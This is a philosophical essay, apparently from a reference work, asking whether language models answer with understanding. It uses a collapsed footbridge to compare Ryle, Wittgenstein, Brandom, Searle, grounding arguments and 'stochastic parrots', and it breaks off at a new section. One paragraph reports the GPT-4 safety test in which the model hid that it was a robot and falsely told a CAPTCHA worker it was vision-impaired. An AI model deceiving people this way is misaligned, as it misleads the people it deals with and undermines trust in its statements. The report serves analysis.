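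Robinson is right that people don't decide by checklist that their friends are intelligent, and that a manufacturer can build a product to pass a published test. But he admits that some cases would be difficult, such as the android in Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda*, which starts as the instrument of a computer and gradually becomes a being with purposes of its own. Someone watching the android would have to notice a change in what it did or in what went on inside it before she had any reason to treat it differently. If a change in how people treated it were enough, they could make any machine intelligent by treating it as intelligent. Robinson ties the word "intelligent" to a relation between us and the thing, but he doesn't say what about the thing would make that relation appropriate.

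## What would count as answering with understanding

Anyone who complains that a model's answer lacks understanding has to say what is missing. They need a criterion, meaning something that makes it correct to say that a person or machine answered with understanding. A confident tone is at most a sign of understanding, since people often sound confident about things they don't understand.

Philosophers have proposed quite different criteria, and one small disaster is enough to compare them. A timber footbridge collapses while fifty people are standing on it to watch a boat race. When it was new it could have held ninety, but rot has since eaten away a third of the depth of its beams. The strength of a rectangular beam against bending depends on its width $b$ and, more steeply, on its depth $d$:

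$$\text{strength} \propto b\,d^2$$

Somebody asks why a bridge fell and hears that rot had weakened the beams and too many people were standing on them. The beams had two-thirds of their depth left and so $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$ of their strength, which is enough for forty people if one ignores the weight of the bridge itself. The engineer who examined the wreck could give the explanation about rot and crowding, but so could a chatbot or a commuter who learned the sentence from the local paper.

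### Ryle on drill and training

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one with his mind on the problem and the other thinking about cricket. Ryle also imagines a parrot that nobody would call logical, even though it squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after somebody has stated premises from which this follows.

Ryle gives the name "intellectualist legend" to the view that the attentive boy does two things, working out the answer in private and then saying it. His main objection is that this view leads to an endless regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person has first considered a suitable rule. He might consider the wrong rule, as when a man about to rescue a drowning swimmer thinks of a cooking recipe. So the considering has to be intelligent too, which means that he must already have considered how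 best to consider, and so on, and nobody could ever get started.

The objection also applies to reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. Writing steps first isn't enough to make the answer an understanding one. The steps may be sensible or foolish, and even if they are sensible, we would still have to explain what makes them more than recitation.

Ryle looks instead at what else the person can do. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, repeating the motions until they are automatic. He learns to shoot and read maps by training, which includes plenty of drill but also criticism and examples that develop his own judgement. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck, we watch how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour. A drunk chess player may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan,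 but spectators will put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't describe the threat he escaped.

A skill shows in many different ways, unlike the brittleness of glass, which shows mostly when something hits it. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can also spot a bad one, work out what mistake made a knot fail, and teach a beginner. Ryle counts understanding other people's performances among these exercises of skill. Following a game of chess requires the same kind of competence as playing it, but less of it.

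He also explains why getting things right isn't enough. A good clock keeps time and a circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but an intelligent being has "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them", which means being ready to notice and correct lapses. On this account, the engineer understood why the footbridge fell if she could also say what to check on the next bridge, find the mistake in a colleague's calculation, and withdraw her explanation if somebody found saw marks on a beam. The commuter has only his one sentence, so he has to guess if someone asks him whether thirty people would have been safe.

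Ryle never tried to translate "she understands" into a list of things she would do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, though many readers have taken him for a behaviourist who wanted to. The article explains that such a translation would fail because the list would never end, and any item on it could turn out false for a reason that again refers to her mind, for example if she gave a wrong answer to tease the questioner. *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) uses Ryle's example of a bird flying south to clarify what he did attempt. Someone who says that the bird is migrating explains the flight by describing it as the exercise of a disposition, not by reporting a second event alongside it. If answering with understanding is like this, no finite set of test questions is equivalent to it, however good the evidence from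 the test may be.

Ryle's account is a poor fit for people who can't retain what they learn. He writes that an intelligent performer is still learning, and that each performance changes the ones after it. But suppose the engineer has a brain injury that stops her from forming lasting memories. She explains the collapse, adjusts her explanation when she hears about the saw marks, and has forgotten the conversation by the next day. She surely understood the collapse while she was explaining it. Similarly, a language model whose weights stay fixed after training can take account of an objection within a conversation and keep nothing afterwards. Being able to correct an answer seems to matter for understanding in a way that permanent improvement doesn't.

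### Wittgenstein on being able to go on

Ryle's friend Ludwig Wittgenstein was just as suspicious of the idea that understanding is a hidden mental event. In one example from his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), somebody writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and a person watching exclaims that he can continue the series. At that moment he might, for example, have thought of the formula $a_n = n^2 + n - 1$, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply found the series familiar and written 41.

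None of these can be what his understanding consists in. He might have continued the series without the formula, and the formula might have occurred to somebody who had no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein therefore turns from the inner event to the circumstances that justify saying "Now I can go on", such as the fact that the person has learned algebra and has used formulas like this before. (What makes one way of going on the right one is a notorious problem in itself.)

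A student who hears about the rot may likewise say "Now I see!" as she pictures a crumbling beam, or even the formula with $d^2$ in it. Then someone shows her two more bridges, one with beams that have lost a third of their depth and one with beams that have lost a third of their width. If she can't say which is weaker, she was wrong to think she understood.

Wittgenstein then discusses reading, by which he means only turning written marks into speech. The commentary *§156* (2013) quotes the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker on why Wittgenstein leaves out understanding what one reads. The example is supposed to shed light on understanding, so it mustn't presuppose it. Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training people to serve as reading machines. When a beginner occasionally makes the right sound, the teacher calls it an accident. Later the pupil gets most words right, and the teacher says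 that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no clear sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, although it would for a machine that began to read when somebody connected two wires.

A language model is an apparatus, but like the pupil, it may have no particular point at which it began to understand questions about bridges, because training changes its weights in many small steps. That wouldn't show that it never came to understand them, just as the lack of a first word doesn't show that the pupil can't read.

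The reading example is also a problem for the view that understanding is only the ability to go on correctly to new cases. Finnish spelling is so regular that a foreigner can quickly learn to read it aloud. She can then correctly read out a page she has never seen without understanding a word. Her performance isn't rote, because her ability extends to new cases, but it is an ability to pronounce. Someone who asks whether she can read Finnish usually wants to know whether she understands it, as *§156* notes of German. Handling new cases counts towards understanding a question only if what the person gets right concerns what the question is about.

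### The parrot that says "red"

The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom have an explanation of what the foreigner lacks. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom builds on Sellars's "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) and considers a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't treat its squawk as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured".

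For Brandom, someone understands a claim if she can tell what follows from it, what conflicts with it and what would be a reason for it. Asserting something is a move in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. The speaker commits herself to what follows from her claim, and has to justify the claim if somebody challenges it.

Someone who understands the claim that rot had weakened the beams knows that the bridge could hold fewer people than when it was new, and that soft, crumbling wood in the wreck would support the claim while sound timber would count against it. The commuter can probably work all this out, because he speaks English and has seen a rotten fence. So, unlike the parrot, he understands the sentence he learned from the paper, though he may still not understand why the bridge fell.

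The inferential account has more difficulty with a woman who has been blind from birth. She knows that scarlet things are red, that red things aren't green and that ripe tomatoes are usually red. She can argue about colours but can't pick out a red cup by sight. Sellars's view allows for this, because he thought that mastering a language includes responding to what one perceives and acting on what one says, as well as drawing inferences. But it isn't obvious how much being unable to see red limits her understanding of the word.

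A model that has learned only from text resembles the blind woman more than the parrot. Brandom's parrot responds correctly to red things but can infer nothing from what it says, whereas a text-only model might draw the right inferences about red things without being able to detect any. People who call language models parrots may mean only that the models repeat their training data, but Brandom's example doesn't support that objection. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, many of the most powerful models now process images and sound as well as text, so the comparison with the blind woman doesn't fit every model either.

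### Understanding why, and grasping connections

The commuter knows why the footbridge fell, in the sense that he read the reason in a trustworthy newspaper and believes it. Alison Hills argues in "Understanding Why" (2016) that this falls short of understanding why it fell, which takes a set of abilities. Applied to the footbridge, they are the abilities to

1. follow somebody else's explanation of the collapse;
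2. explain the collapse in one's own words;
3. conclude, from the facts about the rot and the crowd, that the bridge would fall;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion about a similar bridge from slightly different facts;
5. pick out the rot and the crowd as the reason, given that the bridge fell;
6. pick out the right reason for the fall of a similar bridge.

If the rot had taken a third of the beams' width and none of their depth, the beams would have kept two-thirds of their strength. That is enough for sixty people, so the bridge would have held the fifty spectators. The engineer can work this out, but the commuter, who learned only that rot weakens beams, will probably say that the bridge would still have fallen.

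Hills's list makes "understanding why" much easier to test, but it relies heavily on explaining. Ryle mentions a sailor boy who can tie complicated knots and see at once when somebody else has tied one badly, but can't describe in words how to do it. Similarly, a carpenter might feel the footbridge give under his boots, order half the crowd off, and be able to say only that he didn't like the way it moved. If he also goes straight to the rotten beam and replaces it with a deeper one, it seems harsh to say that he knows when a bridge is about to fall but doesn't understand why. Language models, by contrast, are best at explaining things in fluent prose, so a test that relies mainly on explanations would tend to overstate their understanding.

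Other philosophers start from the connections themselves. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and other relations that connect a body of information. He thinks one can have it by luck. Suppose a reader happens to pick the only good book from a shelf of nonsense about the footbridge. Many philosophers would deny that she knows why the bridge fell, because she could easily have picked a false account. Kvanvig would say she still understands why it fell, if she has grasped how the rot, the beams and the crowd are connected. Stephen Grimm replied in "Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?" (2006) that this kind of luck rules out understanding too.

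The dispute matters for language models because they learn from text that contains both good and bad explanations. If Kvanvig is right, a model that has picked up the correct connections can still count as understanding even though it might have picked up incorrect ones instead. On Grimm's view, whether the model understands also depends on how reliably its training leads to the truth.

"Grasp" is a metaphor, and the philosopher James Woodward offers one way to replace it. According to *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), he ties grasping to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. On this reading, someone who grasps the connection between rot and collapse can say what would have happened with less rot, a smaller crowd or thicker beams.

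Connections can be coherent but false. A man who believes that saboteurs loosened the bolts may answer every "what if" question consistently. He understands his own theory, but not why the bridge fell. Still, it would be too strict to require everything in an explanation to be true. The formula for the beams ignores knots in the wood, just as physicists reason about frictionless planes. Chen and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether such idealisations contribute to understanding although they are false, or whether only the accurate part of the explanation contributes. Either way, the saboteur story is not an idealisation, because it gets the cause wrong.

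### Models, abilities and histories

In 2023 AI researchers were arguing about whether language models understand language in any humanlike sense. Chen and colleagues think such questions should specify both the system S and the target T that it may or may not understand. The commuter understands one target, the sentence in the newspaper, but not another, the collapse. A model by itself, the same model with a calculator and a file of inspection reports, and the model together with an engineer who guides it step by step are three different systems. If the model and the engineer together explain the collapse, it doesn't follow that the model could have done so alone.

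The main example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air friction. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode disagrees because EQUATION's formula reflects something about why objects fall as they do.

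Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on the facts. Dr Benchmark thinks good performance is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode treats it as indirect evidence of something inside the program. Chen and colleagues call these two types of account ability-based and model-based. Ryle's and Hills's accounts are ability-based, and so is Wittgenstein's, at least as Chen and colleagues read him.

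Someone who holds an ability-based account doesn't have to agree with Dr Benchmark, because they can count a wider range of performances than one test. For example, if the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. But it is hard to decide how much ability a finite number of answers shows. EQUATION might do well with stones and badly with feathers, so its success with stones doesn't settle whether it understands falling objects in general or only heavy ones. A system that has the ability may also do badly under unusual conditions, and one that lacks it may do well because its developers tuned it to a familiar test.

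On model-based accounts, the system has to contain something that corresponds to the structure of the target. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes three conditions: the system contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect this model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks that present deep learning systems often meet these conditions but usually fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn is only weakly unified. For example, a network might accurately predict when footbridges will collapse without using anything that also applies to shelves and diving boards. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding that a model's internal workings might support.

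An internal model counts as understanding only if it guides what the person or system does. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but who often misapplies it. Few people would say that he understands the law. Much the same is true of an engineer whose brain encodes the formula for beams, but who measures the rot in the footbridge and still lets fifty people onto it.

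Some philosophers add that a system must have the right history. An image classifier may label a picture "class 949", and on their view this is a response to strawberries because people trained the classifier on pictures of strawberries. Chen and colleagues also describe an AI therapist that has talked with a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different but very similar Alex would have left it in the same internal state, yet it seems natural to say that it understands only the Alex it has met. Similarly, if two identical footbridges rotted in the same way and fell on the same day, history might decide which collapse an answer is about. It is less clear that history can turn a recited answer into an understanding one, since the commuter was reciting a sentence that did trace back to the right bridge, through a reporter who had been there.

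Chen and colleagues also consider whether understanding requires subjective experience, which is most plausible for things like grief or love. A person may need to have felt grief to understand it fully, but can understand why rotten beams break without any special feeling. They add that experience doesn't readily explain the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

They don't choose between models and abilities, and they allow for hybrid accounts that combine the two. There is a good reason to combine them when judging a single answer. The engineer has every ability on Hills's list, but if she is tired she may just repeat the sentence from the newspaper, and that answer is as mechanical, in the rote sense, as the commuter's. Ryle made this point about a marksman, whose spectators want to know both whether he has the skill and whether he used it for this shot. We can often tell from the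 care a person takes, but a language model's answers look equally careful either way, so we may need evidence about how the particular answer was produced.

### Five criteria and the evidence for them

Engineers have begun to write their own lists. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) defines "understand" by five measurable tests for machines. A machine understands a statement to the degree that it can check the statement against what it already holds, connect its terms to known things, derive consequences, run the calculations its terms call for, and report the limits of what the machine holds. It doesn't claim that a system that passes all five is intelligent in any wider sense. Most of the list has a counterpart in the philosophers' accounts, but the last test is a useful addition, since an engineer who hasn't yet seen the wreck and says so answers better than one who blames rot because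 it is the usual cause.

The accounts of understanding suggest five criteria for an answer about the footbridge.

| Criterion | In the case of the footbridge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extension to new cases | Seeing that fifty people would have been safe if the beams had lost a third of their width and none of their depth | Answers to changed questions that were not in the training data |
| Correction of errors | Giving up the explanation if the timber proves sound and somebody has sawn through a beam, but not because a questioner keeps saying "Are you sure?" | Responses to planted mistakes, good objections and mere insistence |
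| Drawing consequences | Concluding that an identical bridge with the same rot can't safely hold more than forty people | Answers to questions that nobody has spelled out, and a search for contradictions among them |
| Giving reasons | Saying how the rot and the crowd together brought the bridge down | The explanation itself, and a check that the answer changes when the stated reasons no longer hold |
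| A suitable inner model | Internal states that stand for depth, width and load, depend on one another as these do in a real beam, and guide the answer | Measurements of internal activity, and deliberate changes to it that alter the answer as predicted |

How much each kind of evidence proves depends on what understanding is taken to be. If understanding is a matter of ability, a system could understand without an inner model, which only helps to explain how the system extends, corrects, infers and explains. If understanding requires the model, those four abilities are signs of understanding, but a system could in principle have all of them without understanding. All five kinds of evidence also come in degrees. Someone who knows that a beam's strength is proportional to the square of its depth understands the collapse better than someone who knows only that rot weakens wood. Someone who can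 also explain why strength depends on the square understands the collapse better still. It does so because a deeper beam has more wood to resist the load, and that wood also has more leverage.

An explanation alone, such as ChatGPT's remark that Vera is a feminine name, is the weakest evidence of understanding. Checking whether the answer changes when the reasons change is more informative. If a chatbot says that the bridge fell because the beams were rotten, and gives the same explanation after being told that they were sound, it did not base its answer on the rot.

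## Arguments that no language model's answer could qualify

Suppose a chatbot explains why a footbridge fell, answers correctly about a dozen altered versions of the bridge, and drops its explanation when somebody reports saw marks on a beam. Some critics would still deny that it understands, because they hold that no answer from a language model could depend on understanding. Their arguments don't rely on the details of any particular answer, so if one of them works, testing the chatbot on more bridges can't show that it understands.

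### The Chinese room

Searle published the best-known of these arguments in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English and batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass him a story and questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rule book and passes back the shapes it prescribes, and the people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote his answers. His target was the story-reading programs of the 1970s. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a good program would answer that he didn't, although the story never says so.

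In later versions Searle reduced the argument to a few lines, which come to this:

1. A program works only on the form of symbols.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
3. Working on form is not enough for a grasp of meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The room is meant to support step 3. In it, Searle does everything the program does, but he still does not know that the story is about a hamburger.

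According to the systems reply, Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place. The man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and nobody expects one part of a brain to understand Chinese either. If anything understands the story, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) sides with this reply and cites Margaret Boden's observation that people, rather than their brains, understand English. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book, do the matching in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

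This answer assumes that any understanding inside Searle's head would have to be his. He doesn't know what the man ordered if somebody asks him in English, but if they ask in Chinese, he writes the characters for "hamburger". His ignorance in English doesn't settle whether the process that handles the Chinese questions amounts to understanding. This objection blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to think the system understands anything.

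Nunes and Antunes also object that Searle never says where the rules come from. They imagine a rule book that records the complete state of a simulated person who knows both Chinese and English, with instructions for updating it. The man in the room would then just be carrying out the simulation, and it hardly seems to matter what he understands. Searle had already considered a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons. He argued that it wouldn't understand Chinese either, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

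Some simulations, however, do what the original does. An artificial heart pumps blood, and a person with an artificial leg walks. Nunes and Antunes quote a principle from the philosopher David Chalmers, that a simulation of something can be the real thing if being that thing depends only on how the system is organised. Pumping meets this condition and wetness doesn't, so the question is which of them understanding is more like. It is more like pumping if it consists of abilities, or of an inner model that guides them. Searle thought understanding was a biological product of the brain, as digestion is of the gut. But he never identified the causal powers that brains have and computers lack. His Chinese room argument can't identify them either, because it shows at most that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

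Chalmers also parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe. The mistake is to treat a running program as if it were only the program's text. Searle could fairly answer that a cake's crumbliness comes from flour and butter, and that he had always said the ingredients matter.

Searle's Chinese room argument probably owes its appeal partly to the small scale of the process it describes. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly two arithmetical operations per weight, or 140 billion operations, to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 4,400 years to produce that token. Imagining a man leafing through a book is a poor guide to whether a process of that size could involve understanding. Searle can still reply that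 if one step adds no meaning, neither do 140 billion, and the calculation doesn't prove him wrong.

### Haugeland's paradox

The philosopher John Haugeland posed a more general problem in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). On the view he was examining, reasoning means manipulating symbols in ways that make sense given what they mean. Whatever manipulates the symbols either takes account of their meanings or doesn't. If it does, it can't be entirely mechanical, because meanings exert no physical force. If it doesn't, it isn't reasoning, because whether a step is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean. It seems to follow that nothing mechanical can reason. But the argument would apply just as well to a brain, if thinking is something its physical parts do.

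Haugeland's solution is to arrange the rules so that steps that depend only on form also respect meaning. His slogan for such systems was that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. Take the sentences "The beams are rotten" and "If the beams are rotten, the bridge is unsafe". A machine can match the shape of the first sentence to the part of the second between "If" and the comma, and print "The bridge is unsafe". This rule never leads from true sentences to a false one, whatever the sentences are about.

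A process as a whole can take account of meaning even if no single step does. So the weak version of the formal charge, that every step depends on the form of the symbols, doesn't imply the strong version, that nothing about the response depends on what the symbols are about. This also weakens step 3 of Searle's argument, because even if form alone guarantees nothing, rules about form can differ a great deal in how well they fit what the symbols mean.

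Logicians can prove that the rule about rotten beams preserves truth, but nobody can do the same for a language model, because nobody chose its rules. Researchers have to find out how closely, if at all, the process that training produced fits the meanings of the words.

Haugeland's solution also leaves open how the symbols come to mean anything. The beads of an abacus stand for numbers because people use them to count. Haugeland called this kind of meaning derivative and contrasted it with original meaning, which a thought has without anyone interpreting it. A critic can therefore accept what Haugeland says about rules and still say that a model's words have only the meaning readers give them.

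### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters and never to the things they refer to. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller turned this problem into an argument about language models.

They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker might use the expression to get across. To understand is to get from $e$ to $i$. Their argument then runs:

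1. Communicative intents concern things outside language.
2. A language model learns from linguistic form alone, which here means marks, sounds or their digital equivalents.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn which intents go with which expressions.
4. So a language model can't learn to understand language.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk easily, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, it can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes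 and nails. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail at this point because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. When they gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story contains two claims. The first is a prediction that the octopus would give itself away. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. *The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) had already asked what would happen if the octopus had also spent twenty years listening in on a transatlantic internet cable, and doubted that it would still fail when asked for help with the bear. The second claim is that the octopus wouldn't understand even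 if nobody ever noticed the switch. Coelho Mollo and Millière rewrite the story so that nobody does, which makes the argument better in principle but also means that no conversation could count against it.

Bender and Koller support their third premise with an example from programming. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run one. They admit that the test is unfair because the data never included the information the model needs, and say that this is their point. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller grant that a learner that could interpret the unit tests could learn some of what Java means, but they classify this as partial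 grounding in addition to form.

That may concede more than they intended. A unit test is text, so if learning from one counts as learning from more than form, much ordinary writing may be more than form too. An example is an accident report that gives the depth of a beam and the load that broke it.

"Climbing towards NLU" also cites research on how children learn language. Dutch children who like German television don't learn German from it, and English-learning infants can pick up the distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a screen. These findings are good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but weaker evidence about a learner that is built differently and reads trillions of words.

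### Whether a word needs something to point at

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning comes from referring to objects. "Justice" and "wit" have meanings, but they don't refer to anything we can point to. People understand the phrases "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though the first doesn't exist and the second can't. Even an ordinary term like "postage stamp" covers things that nobody has considered. Stamps might be made of glass, be larger than a house, or sprout wings and fly the letter to its address. We could still recognise them as stamps, because we know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it.

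On this account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mostly from how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. The theory is closely related to Brandom's view about inferences. Piantadosi and Hill think that a language model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although nobody showed it a zinc ion, it often leaves the right kind of gap where one belongs, with the surrounding parts of the protein in place.

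They concede that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, just as people who didn't know that water is H₂O couldn't have picked it out by its chemistry. But the word "water" meant something before anyone knew what water was made of, and they see no reason to call the octopus's "coconut" meaningless just because part of the word's role is missing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent, so something has to determine which one is about our world. If "left" and "right" were swapped in everything anybody has written, including every remark about which hand most people write with, all the relations between the words would stay the same, but every direction would be wrong. Researchers have found that the arrangement of colour words inside some language models resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière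 argue that a resemblance isn't enough, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

They think that a model's words can nevertheless refer to the world, for a different reason. People use "grounding" for a link to sensory images, to other words, to what a conversation partner has accepted or to a database, and each of these links one representation to another. Only what they call referential grounding connects a representation to the thing itself. Drawing on theories of how brain states come to be about anything, they say it has two components. The first is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. This connection may be very indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to the uranium itself. A language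 model, they argue, is one more link in such a chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar argument from Mandelkern and Linzen, who note that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has long used his name.

The second ingredient, function, explains how a representation can be wrong. A state can misrepresent only if it has a function that it can fail to perform. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke has no function of indicating fire. Functions come from a history of selection or learning. Next-token training alone gives a model only the function of predicting tokens correctly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds the function of answering truthfully, because raters reward truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. On this view, if a model trained this way names Houston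 as the capital of Texas, it is wrong about Texas and not only about text.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Raters reward what they believe and like, so a rater who thinks Houston is the capital will reward "Houston". A model might therefore acquire the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that children learn words from parents who are sometimes mistaken, and that the developers told the raters to look for truth. That reply is reasonable, but it makes reference depend on how carefully the raters worked.

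On the sceptical side, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, since they work on content that people have already connected to the world. Somebody who talks about uranium may borrow that word, but she has connected "metal", "heavy" and "grey" to the world for herself, whereas a text-only model borrows every word it uses. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose work the idea of borrowed reference draws on, required the borrower to intend to refer to the same stuff as everyone else, and it is disputed whether a model can intend that.

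Even a complete solution to the grounding problem wouldn't show that models understand. Brandom's parrot has ample contact with red things but doesn't understand "red". Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly claim only that models can have states that are about the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and the answer is that it removes an obstacle.

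### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings of text, so their argument doesn't apply to most of what people now call language models. They accept that training on text together with other data could teach meaning, to the extent that the other data reflect what speakers intend, so it matters what each added kind of data contributes.

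Bender and Koller imagined a model that was trained on text and photographs with nothing connecting the two, and was then asked how many dogs in a picture were jumping. A model trained on captioned pictures has that connection, so it meets this challenge. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would still be predicting records of other people's encounters with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such records contain far more information about the world than text does, but they consider this a difference of degree.

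Feedback from raters brings in a standard outside the text, though they may apply it badly. Some training doesn't use raters. Keller and Eisenmann mention AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics trained by reinforcement learning. The software that checks formal proofs accepts or rejects a step regardless of what anyone would like to be true. Proofs aren't tested physically, as footbridges are, but a model that learns from whether its programs run or its proofs hold must meet a standard beyond human approval.

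Tools can connect a chatbot to the world directly, rather than through text. If a chatbot can read a load sensor on the footbridge, the reading drops when ten people step off, and its answer about safety can change without anybody having written about those people. A bathroom scale is connected to the world in the same way and understands nothing, so the connection matters only if the rest of the system makes suitable use of the reading. A database is a weaker case, because somebody still has to explain how its entries got their meaning.

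With these additions, "no contact with the world" is no longer an argument against all models. One can ask which of a particular system's words are connected to something besides other words, and whether those connections affect its answers.

### Stochastic parrots

A second argument in Bender and Koller's work concerns the speaker's intentions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model produces text without communicative intent or any model of the world or the reader's state of mind. They say it could not have these, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The text seems coherent because readers are so used to looking for a speaker's meaning that they supply one. The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot because it strings together bits of language by probability, without reference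 to meaning.

The part about readers is well supported. ELIZA's users saw understanding in a program of a few dozen keywords. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also warn against imagining a mind behind fluent text. But a tendency to see understanding where there is none doesn't show that language models lack it, just as seeing faces in clouds is no reason to doubt that people have faces.

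The other part of the argument is an inference from how developers trained a model to what the model can contain. Piantadosi and Hill deny that anyone can work this out from the training data, and think large models probably plan implicitly as they write. Millière and Buckner are more doubtful. Suppose a model ends a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position". A human author would have meant either that the company was doing well or that the woman was. It isn't clear that the model meant one rather than the other. Human intentions are also more stable than a model's answers. A model will give correct information about birds when a user asks it to answer as an ornithologist, and deny that birds exist when the user asks for a conspiracy theorist.

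Against this, Millière and Buckner describe a safety test from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model needed a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, then told him that it had a vision impairment. This looks like a plan to make the worker believe something, although people had set the goal and a single anecdote from a company's own report is weak evidence.

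The argument from intentions has a more basic limit. Bender and Koller define understanding as working out what a speaker intends, which a listener can do without intending to communicate anything. If models have no communicative intentions, it follows that they never mean anything by their answers, but not that they fail to understand the questions. Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He may well have been right, but a clerk who doesn't care about a tax form can still understand it.

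*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* suggests telling real communicative intent from merely steered output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That question is useful for a company that sells medical advice, but it is a poor test of understanding. A four-year-old may explain exactly why her tower of bricks fell over, even though nobody holds her accountable for the explanation.

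### "It just predicts the next word"

The most common argument is that a language model doesn't understand because it just predicts the next word, and something that just predicts the next word doesn't understand.

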